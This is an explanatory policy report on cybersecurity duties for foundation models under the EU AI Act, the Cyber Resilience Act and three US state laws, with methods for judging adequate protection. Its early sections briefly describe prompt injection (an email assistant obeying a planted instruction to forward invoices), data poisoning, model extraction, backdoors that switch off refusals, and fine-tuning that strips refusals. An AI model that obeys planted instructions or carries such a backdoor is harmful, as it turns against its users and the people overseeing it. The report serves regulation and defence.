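# Cybersecurity requirements for foundation models and how to decide what level of protection is appropriate

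## What a foundation model's security covers, and where the legal duty came from

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained on a broad range of data, and people can adapt the model to many different tasks. Most chatbots, coding assistants and image generators run on one. Training such a model is expensive, and a stolen or sabotaged copy can do damage far beyond the company that made it, so lawmakers have begun to require its maker, the model provider, to defend it against attack. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 states this duty most directly. Its *Article 55* requires providers of the most capable models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and EU authorities have been able to enforce this since August 2026. The Act does not state how much protection is adequate.

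### One model, many applications

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021. *AI Cybersecurity Standardisation and Its Overlap with DSA and CRA* (Rampášek, 2023) points out that the underlying techniques are older. The scale of training changed, and with it how widely people could reuse the results. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which hold everything the model has learned to do. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its maker's help or knowledge.

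A single model reaches many applications by several routes. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* mentions software libraries, direct download, physical copies and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which another company's software sends requests to the model and gets answers back. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds cloud services and models already built into an application. A firm that sells recruitment software might send each CV to a provider's model over an API and never hold the weights. A maker of medical software might instead download a model whose weights are public and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the firm's own data. Neither firm has seen the data the model first learned from, and neither could easily tell if someone had tampered with it. Rampášek calls this dependence of many products on the same few models homogenisation, and warns that one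 deficiency in the underlying model can cause failures across all of them.

The recruitment firm's product is an AI system, and the model is one part of it. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, list other parts a system can have: user interfaces, sensors, databases, network components, and filters that process the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Act sets different duties for models and systems, but the distinction between them is unclear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes existing definitions of "AI model" as sparse, fragmented, and often derived from definitions of a system. The Act, for example, defines a "general-purpose AI model", its term for a foundation model, as an AI model that displays "significant generality", without first defining an AI model.

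### What an attacker can go after

Computer security traditionally protects three properties of a system. Confidentiality means outsiders cannot read or copy information they should not have. Integrity means nobody alters the system without permission, and availability means it works when its users need it. All three apply to each part of a foundation model that an attacker might target.

| Target | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
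|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An intruder copies them and runs the model elsewhere | An insider edits them so that a secret phrase switches off the model's refusals | Ransomware locks every copy |
| Training data | A leak exposes private records in the data set | Someone plants false documents in it | A wiped disk halts training |
| Training code | A departing engineer takes the training recipe to a rival | A rigged software library slips in a back door | An attacker deletes the code and its backups |
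| Servers | Malware reads customers' conversations from memory | An intruder swaps in a different model | Sabotaged cooling shuts the data centre down |
| Interface | A stolen access key opens a customer's stored files | An attacker changes requests on their way to the model | A flood of requests crowds out paying users |
| The model's behaviour | Clever questions draw out private text that the model memorised | A planted instruction turns the model against its user | A crafted input sends the model into endless output |

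The first four rows will be mostly familiar to a security engineer, except perhaps for what is at stake. A provider cannot recall stolen weights the way a bank can replace a stolen card number. The last row is less familiar, because someone who attacks the model's behaviour may not break into any system or alter any file, and may be a paying customer using the same interface as everyone else.

Three kinds of attack need names here, since ordinary software has no close equivalent of them.

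In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows them. For example, an email assistant might open a message containing the line "forward the last ten invoices to this address" and send them.

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change how the model behaves. The attacker may not need access to the provider's machines, because providers collect much of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

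Model extraction reproduces a model's abilities without copying its weights. The attacker sends the model a large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers.

### From every foundation model to a few

The first draft of the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, did not explicitly cover foundation models. *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, attributes this to timing, since the Commission prepared the text around 2019 and 2020, when such models were still a niche. The draft followed the pattern of product-safety law. It required high-risk systems, meaning AI applications in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices, to reach an appropriate level of cybersecurity "in the light of their intended purpose" (the Commission's wording, as the European Parliament later reprinted it alongside its amendments). That standard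 did not suit foundation models, which have no single intended purpose.

The European Parliament tried to close the gap on 14 June 2023, when it adopted amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Among them was a new Article 28b, which would have required every foundation model to achieve "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity". (Corrigibility is, roughly, how readily people can correct a model or stop it.) The duty would have applied before release, whether the provider sold the model on its own, embedded it in a product, offered it as a service or gave it away under an open-source licence. Members justified the duty on the grounds that companies building applications on someone else's model have no control over how the provider develops it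 and little bargaining power. In the same amendments, they conceded that expertise in assessing such models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still under development.

Article 28b never became law. While negotiators worked on the final text, Google (2023) urged them to regulate general-purpose AI only where it served high-risk applications, and to rely on a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. It also called thresholds based on computing power unsuitable for measuring risk. It is hard to tell from the texts how much influence such lobbying had. The compromise includes both a code of practice and a binding duty for models above a threshold based mainly on training computation. Members approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).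 The position they adopted expressly replaces the June 2023 amendments (European Parliament, 2024).

| | Draft Article 28b | Article 55(1)(d) | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Since August 2025 | From December 2027 at the earliest |
| Who must comply | Providers of every foundation model | Providers of systemic-risk models, the Act's stricter class | Providers of high-risk systems |
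| What the duty covers | The model, throughout its lifecycle | The model and its physical infrastructure | The whole system, throughout its lifecycle |
| Required level | "Appropriate levels" of six qualities, cybersecurity among them | "An adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | "An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" |
| How to test it | Methods such as model evaluation with independent experts, documented analysis and extensive testing | No method for this duty; a separate point requires adversarial testing for systemic risks | No method for cybersecurity; the Commission is to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness |

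The group bound by the duty shrank the most. Under the EU AI Act's rules on models, a provider has no cybersecurity duty for a model below the systemic-risk line, as Nolte and colleagues confirm. If the recruitment firm builds on such a model, the firm has the duty to secure the result, though whether it should is disputed. That duty starts only when Article 15 of the Act applies, on 2 December 2027 for uses like hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

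The final Act also changed what the duty protects. In Article 28b of Parliament's draft, cybersecurity was one of several qualities that the provider had to design into the model. Article 55 treats the model more as a valuable object to guard, along with the buildings and machines that house it, which Article 28b did not mention. The other qualities dropped out. Nolte and colleagues found no explicit duty to make general-purpose models robust, meaning resilient against accidental errors and unfamiliar data. High-risk systems, by contrast, must be both robust and secure, and Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring a separate assessment of each component, including the model, before the system is assessed as a whole.

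The final text is least detailed on testing. Article 28b named testing methods and included a role for independent experts. Article 55 requires providers to test their models by attacking them, but the stated purpose is "identifying and mitigating systemic risks", and the EU AI Act's *Recital 114* accepts internal testing as well as independent external testing. Nolte and colleagues treat these tests as the way to ensure the model's cybersecurity, which seems right for only part of the duty. They note that red teaming an AI model means simulating attacks on the model, while traditional security red teaming probes whole systems and networks. A provider could therefore test its model with many hostile prompts and still not know whether an intruder can copy the weights.

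Lawmakers trimmed the EU AI Act's *Article 15* in a similar way. Parliament had wanted high-risk systems to follow "security by design and by default", to use state-of-the-art measures, and to involve the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in emerging problems. The adopted article includes none of this, but it keeps Parliament's longer list of attacks. The Commission had named data poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err (adversarial examples) and the vague "model flaws". The final article adds model poisoning, which is tampering with ready-made components used in training, and confidentiality attacks.

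### The attacks behind the wording

The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, are not strictly binding, but they show what worried the legislators. Those worries were different for systems and models.

Recital 76 of the EU AI Act, which concerns high-risk systems, is mostly about outsiders who manipulate a system's behaviour. It names data poisoning, adversarial attacks and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). It also covers weaknesses in the ordinary computing infrastructure the system runs on.

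For systemic-risk models, Recital 115 of the EU AI Act is mainly about preventing the model from being leaked or stolen. It lists accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. It also lists "circumvention of safety measures", which Nolte and colleagues equate with jailbreaking, or prompting a model to produce output it is meant to refuse. A provider that secures its weights perfectly but releases a model anyone can jailbreak has therefore addressed only some of the listed threats.

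Nolte and colleagues argue that the Act splits what earlier EU law had treated as one subject, so that "cybersecurity" covers deliberate attacks and "robustness" covers everything unintentional. That split fits Article 15 but fits poorly with Recital 115, which puts accidental leakage first on its list. If an employee uploads the weights to a public site by mistake, there is no attacker, yet the legislators plainly meant providers to prevent this. "Cybersecurity" therefore seems to have a wider meaning for models than for systems.

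Recital 115 is less definite than draft Article 28b about when protection must begin. The draft covered the whole lifecycle, but the recital extends protection along the lifecycle only "if appropriate", and Article 55(1)(d) does not mention the lifecycle. It is therefore arguable whether the duty covers a half-trained model on a provider's servers months before release, even though the model might already be worth stealing.

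Of the three attacks defined earlier, only data poisoning appears by name in these articles and recitals. Model extraction fits under "confidentiality attacks", which Nolte and colleagues describe as attempts to extract information about the training data or the model itself. Prompt injection is harder to classify. The closest phrase in Article 15 refers to inputs designed to cause a mistake. A model that obeys a planted instruction has arguably made a mistake, but it was also trained to follow instructions.

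### No level in any of them

The final Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models and "appropriate" cybersecurity for high-risk systems. Nolte and colleagues consider whether the two words set different levels of protection or the same one. By English dictionary definitions, "adequate" means good enough and "appropriate" means right for the situation, which could be more demanding. The law might settle for a minimum for general-purpose models because a provider cannot foresee all their uses. However, Recital 115 uses both words in a single sentence about the same measures, and the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use one word for both. EU law gives every official language version equal force, so the view that the two levels are the same looks stronger, but it still leaves that level unknown.

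For high-risk systems, Nolte and colleagues gather the relevant considerations from several articles of the Act: the system's intended purpose, the generally acknowledged state of the art, the relevant circumstances and risks, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also note that a system must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks. They infer a slightly lower standard for security, perhaps because a provider has less control over what attackers do. These considerations guide a judgement but don't set a required level of protection. Providers of systemic-risk models have less guidance, because a foundation model has no intended purpose to assess. Article 55 lets them rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard that brings a legal presumption of compliance) is published. Those who follow neither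 must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which again leaves "adequate" unexplained. Nolte and colleagues end by asking the standards bodies to define the level.

Suppose two providers have comparable models. One encrypts its weights and lets forty employees use them, which would probably stop a criminal gang but probably not a foreign intelligence service that had recruited one of those employees. The other spends several times as much to stop the intelligence service as well. Both can call their protection adequate, and if a regulator disagreed with the first provider, nothing in Article 55 or its recitals would resolve the disagreement.

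## Finding out which security duties apply to a given model

In the EU, a company's security duties for a model depend on the answers to five questions. The duties are cumulative, so a firm that trains a large model and also sells a hiring tool built on it can owe several at once.

| Question | Test | Security duty if the answer is yes | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a general-purpose model? | More than 10^23 training operations, and able to produce language, images or video | None from this alone | 2 August 2025 |
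| Does it pass the systemic-risk threshold? | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | Article 55, for the model and its physical infrastructure | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Has someone modified it heavily? | The modification took over a third of the original training computation | The modifier becomes a provider, for its modification | As for the original model |
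| Is it inside a high-risk system? | A use on the AI Act's list, or a safety role in a regulated product | Article 15, for the provider of the system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Is it part of a product under the Cyber Resilience Act? | Software or hardware on the EU market that connects to a device or network | Security throughout the product's support period | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest |

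The dates for high-risk systems are those set by the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the Act's original dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when its date arrives is generally exempt from Article 15 unless its design later changes significantly. Providers that had a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but they are not exempt.

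### Counting the operations

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech could meet both criteria and still lack the "significant generality" that the Act's definition requires.

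The systemic-risk threshold is a hundred times higher. For most language models, a provider can estimate where its model falls relative to these thresholds from the number of parameters (weights) it has and the number of tokens (word fragments) it trained on.

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the way training works. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust that parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. For two models trained on 15 trillion tokens:

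- 400 billion parameters: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25
- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

The larger model's training compute is above 10^25 floating-point operations, so its provider has the model-level security duty under Article 55. The smaller model reaches 63% of that threshold, and its provider does not have that duty. With this much training text, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

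For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, the formula counts only the parameters used. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time would need about 4.5 × 10^24 operations for the same text. Using the full trillion would give 9 × 10^25 and put the model in the wrong class.

Later training counts too, because the Act refers to the cumulative computation used for training. If the provider of the 70-billion-parameter model trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, another 3.7 × 10^24 operations would bring it to the threshold. Releasing the result under a new name would not restart the count. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, changes made by the original provider are part of the same model's lifecycle and never create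 a new model.

An annex to the European Commission's guidelines also covers hardware-based estimates, in which the provider multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 60 days, perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. An auditor who has both estimates can check one against the other.

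A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue in the same notification that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. The provider of the 70-billion-parameter model is therefore free of the duty unless the Commission designates the model.

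Article 55 does not make clear whether a model needs protection while it is still being trained, but providers that sign the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to protecting a systemic-risk model throughout its lifecycle, including development before release. The safety and security chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and other experts, lets them phase in the measures as the model becomes more capable. The commitment ends when they publish the weights or securely delete them, so a signatory that plans to publish a model's weights must still protect them until then.

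### When a modifier becomes a provider

A medical-software maker that downloads a model and fine-tunes it almost certainly does not become a model provider itself. The European Commission applies provider duties to someone who modifies a model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of clinical notes would take about 4.2 × 10^20, which is one five-thousandth of that threshold.

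If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold instead becomes a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields. This fallback can be much stricter. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it lowers the threshold from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, a factor of about 63. A company planning heavy modifications therefore has good reason to find out how its supplier trained the model.

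Computation is only a proxy for the underlying test, which Freshfields describes as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's refusals, which arguably changes the risk a great deal, while using far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification, according to Orrick. This limit works for documentation, since a company can describe its own changes separately, but it is hard to see how it would work for security. If the modifier holds the weights of a closed model under licence, a thief who copies the modified version also gets the original's abilities.

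### Duties that come with the product

Whether Article 15 applies depends on what a system is used for, regardless of the size of the model inside it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. The recruitment firm's CV sorter therefore falls under Article 15 even if it runs on the 70-billion-parameter model.

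The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU regulation of 2024, applies to "products with digital elements", which include most connected devices and most software that people install. A phone app with a built-in chatbot is clearly covered. A model that customers reach only through a website or an API generally isn't, because the regulation covers remote servers only when a product needs them for one of its functions and the product's manufacturer is responsible for their software. A model provider's servers can therefore be covered if the provider's own app relies on them. If another company's app calls the same model, the servers probably aren't covered through that app, but that company must take due care in choosing the components it builds in.

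It is less clear whether a bare file of weights counts as a product, because the regulation defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that code reads. A company that publishes weights outside any commercial activity is exempt either way. Medical devices and cars are also exempt because they have their own security rules, so the medical-software maker can probably ignore this regulation. The recruitment firm can probably ignore it too if it offers only a web service, but not if it sells a program that clients install.

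Some high-risk systems fall under both EU laws. If such a system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This saves some duplicate work but still doesn't specify the level of protection needed, because the first of those requirements is also "an appropriate level of cybersecurity", "based on the risks". The reporting rules are more concrete. Since September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning, even if it sold the product years ago.

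### How well computation tracks danger

The 10^25 threshold is practical because companies can estimate their computation before training starts. Training above it is also expensive, so it mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. But the threshold works as a guide to danger only if models trained with more computation are reliably more capable, and the relationship between computation and capability has weakened.

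Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. He still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to his colleague Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer.

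A fixed threshold therefore lets through more capable models each year. Suppose a better training method produced a model with the 400-billion-parameter model's abilities using a quarter of the computation. The new model would need 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, but would be just as dangerous if stolen. The Commission can amend the threshold, but it would have to do so repeatedly.

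The kind of training matters as well as the amount. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, was about the same. But GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Unlike pretraining loss, a count of training operations includes that later stage, but it gives every operation the same weight regardless of how much capability it adds.

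OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o3. Computation is a poor guide to how much protection a particular model needs, but it seems good enough for deciding which providers must examine their models closely, since the Act lets providers rebut the presumption and lets the Commission add models below the threshold.

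### The exemption for models weaker than an open one

Commitment 6 of the Code of Practice, which covers security, exempts any systemic-risk model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that the public can download. This is presumably because people gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

How many models this exempts depends on how far open models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a given score on a general index and the release of the weights of an open model with the same score. The best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. When its weights came out on 4 November 2026, it was 64 days behind, matching the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September.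 By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no open model had overtaken Kimi.

On that index, every publicly available closed model released before September 2026 became inferior to an open one on 4 November. A provider that had signed the Code could have stopped applying Commitment 6 to such a model that day. If the gap stays at about three months, a frontier model would need the Code's protections for roughly three months after release, and a model released more than about three months behind the frontier would not need them after release.

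Open models lag further behind in hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026, the best open model on the index, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. By this measure, protection would last about twice as long.

The choice of index matters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of two models from April 2026 that AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, credits with some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. On Raschka's general index, GPT-5.5 has been exempt since 4 November. On Epoch's cyber index, the cutoff in October was somewhere between mid-March and mid-April, so GPT-5.5 was very close to it.

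Even two tests of hacking ability can give different results for the same model. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow tasks as a closed model four months older. On longer exercises in simulated networks, its nearest match was a closed model seven months older than GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

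The measured lag of open models also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, perhaps because public questions end up in training data. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its own general index in the first part of 2026.

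The Code does not explain how to measure "inferior". A single overall score would be simple but could hide the ability that makes theft dangerous. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, so the best open model overall need not be the best at hacking. A provider could claim the exemption by pointing to Kimi's overall score, even if its own model were better at hacking.

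A stricter reading would compare the models one risk at a time and apply the exemption only if an open model is ahead on each. The Code gives some support for this, since its recitals call for interpreting every commitment in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, and it already requires providers to define measurable capability tiers for most of those risks. The words "at least one model" also suggest that a single open model has to be ahead on every risk. That requirement may be too strict, because a thief who can download one open model that is better at hacking and another that is better at chemistry has little reason to steal a model that is second best at both.

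A fair comparison would also test both models without safeguards, because anyone who steals a closed model's weights can remove the filters and refusals its provider uses to restrict it. The Code's Measure 7.3 requires a written justification from a provider that treats its model as "similarly safe or safer" than another, but does not list one for this exemption, so a provider apparently does not have to explain why it qualifies.

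The line between models that must be protected and those that need not be can also move suddenly. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index in October. If the two were also level on the index Raschka used, Gemini 4 Argon was level with a free model by early November. Google would still have had to protect it, because a tie does not make a model inferior, but the next strong open release could have ended that commitment immediately, and an update to Gemini could then have restored it. No provider could sensibly remove and restore its defences each time this happened, and one that keeps a stronger model on the same servers has to protect those servers anyway.

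A more basic problem is that the exemption lifts all of Commitment 6, even though a better free model reduces only the harm from theft. A back door planted in a model that thousands of businesses use can do just as much damage whether or not a stronger model is available for download. Article 55 has no such exemption, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that uses the exemption would be wise to drop only the measures aimed at theft.

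### Publishing duties in three US states

Three American states instead require large developers to publish their own security practices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

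This is more specific than Article 55, since it names insiders and covers tampering as well as theft, but it sets no minimum. A company would comply on this point by following the practices it published, even if they were modest, and would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it ignored them. Companies may also black out parts of what they publish to protect their security, so outsiders might learn little from it.

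California's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's. If McCandlish's figures mean that most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, California's clause on weights may not cover them, although the EU duty covers any that took more than 10^25. This could depend on whether his figures include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which California counts towards the total. California also requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft leads to death or injury.

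New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version passed in June 2025 came closer to setting a level of protection, because it would have required developers to describe "reasonable" protections against unauthorised access, including by "sophisticated actors". Later amendments brought the law close to California's approach, in which developers publish their frameworks. It has the same revenue threshold as California's law but allows only 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers.

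Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

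## Ways to decide how much protection is enough

A provider that knows which duties apply to it still has to decide what "adequate" or "appropriate" protection requires, such as how many employees may access the weights and whether to encrypt them while they are in use. Courts, safety regulators and economists have developed methods for deciding when someone has done enough about a risk, and five of them could apply to a foundation model.

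| Method | When the provider may stop | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of controls | Every control on the list is in place | Any trained auditor |
| State of the art or common practice | Its protections match those of competent peers | Someone who knows how the peers protect their models |
| Cost against expected loss | Another euro of security would prevent less than a euro of loss | Someone with the provider's own estimates of risk and cost |
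| Reasonable practicability | Any further measure would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth | A specialist inspector, and in the end a court |
| Limit on remaining risk | The chance of harm is below a published figure | Anyone able to measure that chance |

### A fixed list of controls

A regulator or standards body can list the measures it expects, such as hardware keys for staff logins, encrypted storage for weights and a log of every access. The provider knows the cost in advance, and two auditors with the same list should reach the same verdict. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) takes a similar approach to ordinary workplaces. It probably makes most of its judgements by comparing what a firm does with documented good practice. A firm that follows good practice rarely has to weigh risks and costs for itself, although its legal duty remains. This works for a hazard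 like a saw blade, which is much the same in every workshop and does not change when a guard is fitted.

Nolte and colleagues point out that no one can anticipate every attack on a machine-learning model, that adversaries keep adapting to defences, and that technical standards can fall behind the technology. An ungraded list of security measures also requires the same protection for a model that writes product descriptions as for one that can hack into a power station. A provider can also satisfy an item without getting the benefit, for instance by encrypting its weights but giving the key to the whole research department.

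A list that closely follows the wording of Article 15, the AI Act's security rule for high-risk systems, might miss that last problem. The article mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity, whereas the EU's data-protection law also requires organisational measures, such as rules on who may do what. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act implicitly requires such measures too.

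### The state of the art

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This standard rises as practice improves, without any amendment to the law. If chips that keep model weights encrypted during use became normal among careful providers, a provider without them would gradually fall below the required level.

The state of the art is hard to define. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, call its meaning vague "to the point of being circular". The Commission's draft request for AI standards defined it as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", so it is unclear whether standards must match that stage or determine it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino find that in medical-device regulation, where the phrase has a longer history, it means something close to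 current good practice in the industry.

That gives the largest companies a good deal of control over the level. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept and speed up product reviews, to avoid losing ground to OpenAI. They acknowledge that Google may have been too cautious before. But they object that the change was driven by commercial rivalry rather than any judgement about the public interest, and that other developers look to companies like Google for good practice.

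HSE partly addresses this by telling its inspectors that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good enough, but an inspector then needs some other standard to judge the practice by. With foundation models, outsiders may also be unable to find out what common practice is, because only a few companies work at the frontier and they have good reasons to keep their defences secret. If none of these companies could keep out a foreign intelligence service, a provider that couldn't either would still match its peers.

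### Cost against expected loss

One approach, from economics, is to estimate what the protection is worth. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents a model for this, which later researchers have extended many times. The model starts from three quantities: the loss if a breach happens, the probability that someone attempts one, and the probability v that an attempt succeeds against the protection already in place. L is the product of the first two, so the expected loss without further spending is vL.

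The firm can spend an amount z on extra security. In a simple version of the model, this reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds to:

v / (αz + 1)

Here α measures how effective spending is. If α is 10^-7 per euro, the first €10 million halves an attack's chance of success, but cutting it to a tenth of its original value takes €90 million in total. The returns diminish, and no finite sum brings the chance to zero.

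The firm wants to minimise its spending plus the expected loss that remains:

z + vL / (αz + 1)

An extra euro reduces the expected loss by vLα / (αz + 1)². The firm should keep spending until that reduction falls to exactly one euro, which happens when (αz + 1)² = vLα. Solving for z gives the best amount:

z = (√(vLα) − 1) / α

If vLα is 1 or less, even the first euro is not worth spending, and the best amount is zero.

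Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is certain to try to steal a provider's weights and would succeed one time in five, so v = 0.2. The theft would cost the provider €500 million in lost business, and α is 10^-7 per euro.

- vLα = 0.2 × (5 × 10^8) × 10^-7 = 10
- z = (√10 − 1) / 10^-7 = €21.6 million
- chance of theft = 0.2 / √10 = 6.3%

The expected loss before spending was €100 million, so the provider spends about 22% of that amount. Gordon and Loeb show that the share never exceeds 25% for this curve, or 37% for two broader families of curves. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, mathematicians later extended the 37% ceiling to many other curves.

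Much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people, such as the victims of cyberattacks that the thieves carry out with it. If the loss to everyone, the provider included, came to €50 billion, the same steps would give:

- vLα = 0.2 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^-7 = 1,000
- z = (√1,000 − 1) / 10^-7 = €306 million
- chance of theft = 0.2 / √1,000 = 0.63%

Raising protection from the level that is best for the provider to the level that is best for society would cost an extra €285 million. That money would prevent about €2.8 billion of expected harm overall, but only €28 million of it would be the provider's own, so a provider that considers only its own accounts will rightly refuse to spend it. A board that applied the 25% ceiling to its own expected loss would never spend more than €25 million, less than a tenth of what would be best for society. Making the provider pay for all the harm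 would close the gap in theory, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

The method therefore has to include the public's loss, and it needs reliable values for v, α and L, which nobody has for model theft. Insurers can count stolen laptops, but there is no comparable record of stolen frontier models, and a careful thief would try to leave no trace. Estimating α would require knowing how much each euro spent on security reduces an intelligence service's chance of success. L depends on what the thieves do with the model and how soon an equally capable one becomes free to download.

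A wrong guess about α alone can change the answer completely. With v and the two losses as before:

| α, per euro | Provider's best spending | Chance of theft | Society's best spending | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | €9 million | 2% | €99 million | 0.2% |
| 10^-7 | €21.6 million | 6.3% | €306 million | 0.63% |
| 10^-8 | Nothing | 20% | €900 million | 2% |

In the last row, security spending achieves so little that the provider's best choice is to give up on security, while society's best choice is to spend more than in either of the other cases. A provider that wanted to justify a small budget could assume a low α, and a regulator would struggle to prove the assumption wrong.

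The best level of spending also depends on the shape of the curve. In the second family that Gordon and Loeb consider, each further €10 million in the example would cut the chance of theft to a fifth of its previous level. The best amount for society to spend would then be about €46 million instead of €306 million. With this curve, it can also be best to spend nothing on extremely vulnerable assets, because protecting them costs more than the reduction in risk is worth.

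Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities, and say they did not intend the model for national or public assets or for catastrophic losses. The model assumes a decision-maker who treats a 1% chance of losing €50 billion as no worse than a certain loss of €500 million, which few people would accept on society's behalf. The €306 million figure shows why the two answers differ, but it comes from applying the model to a problem it was not built for.

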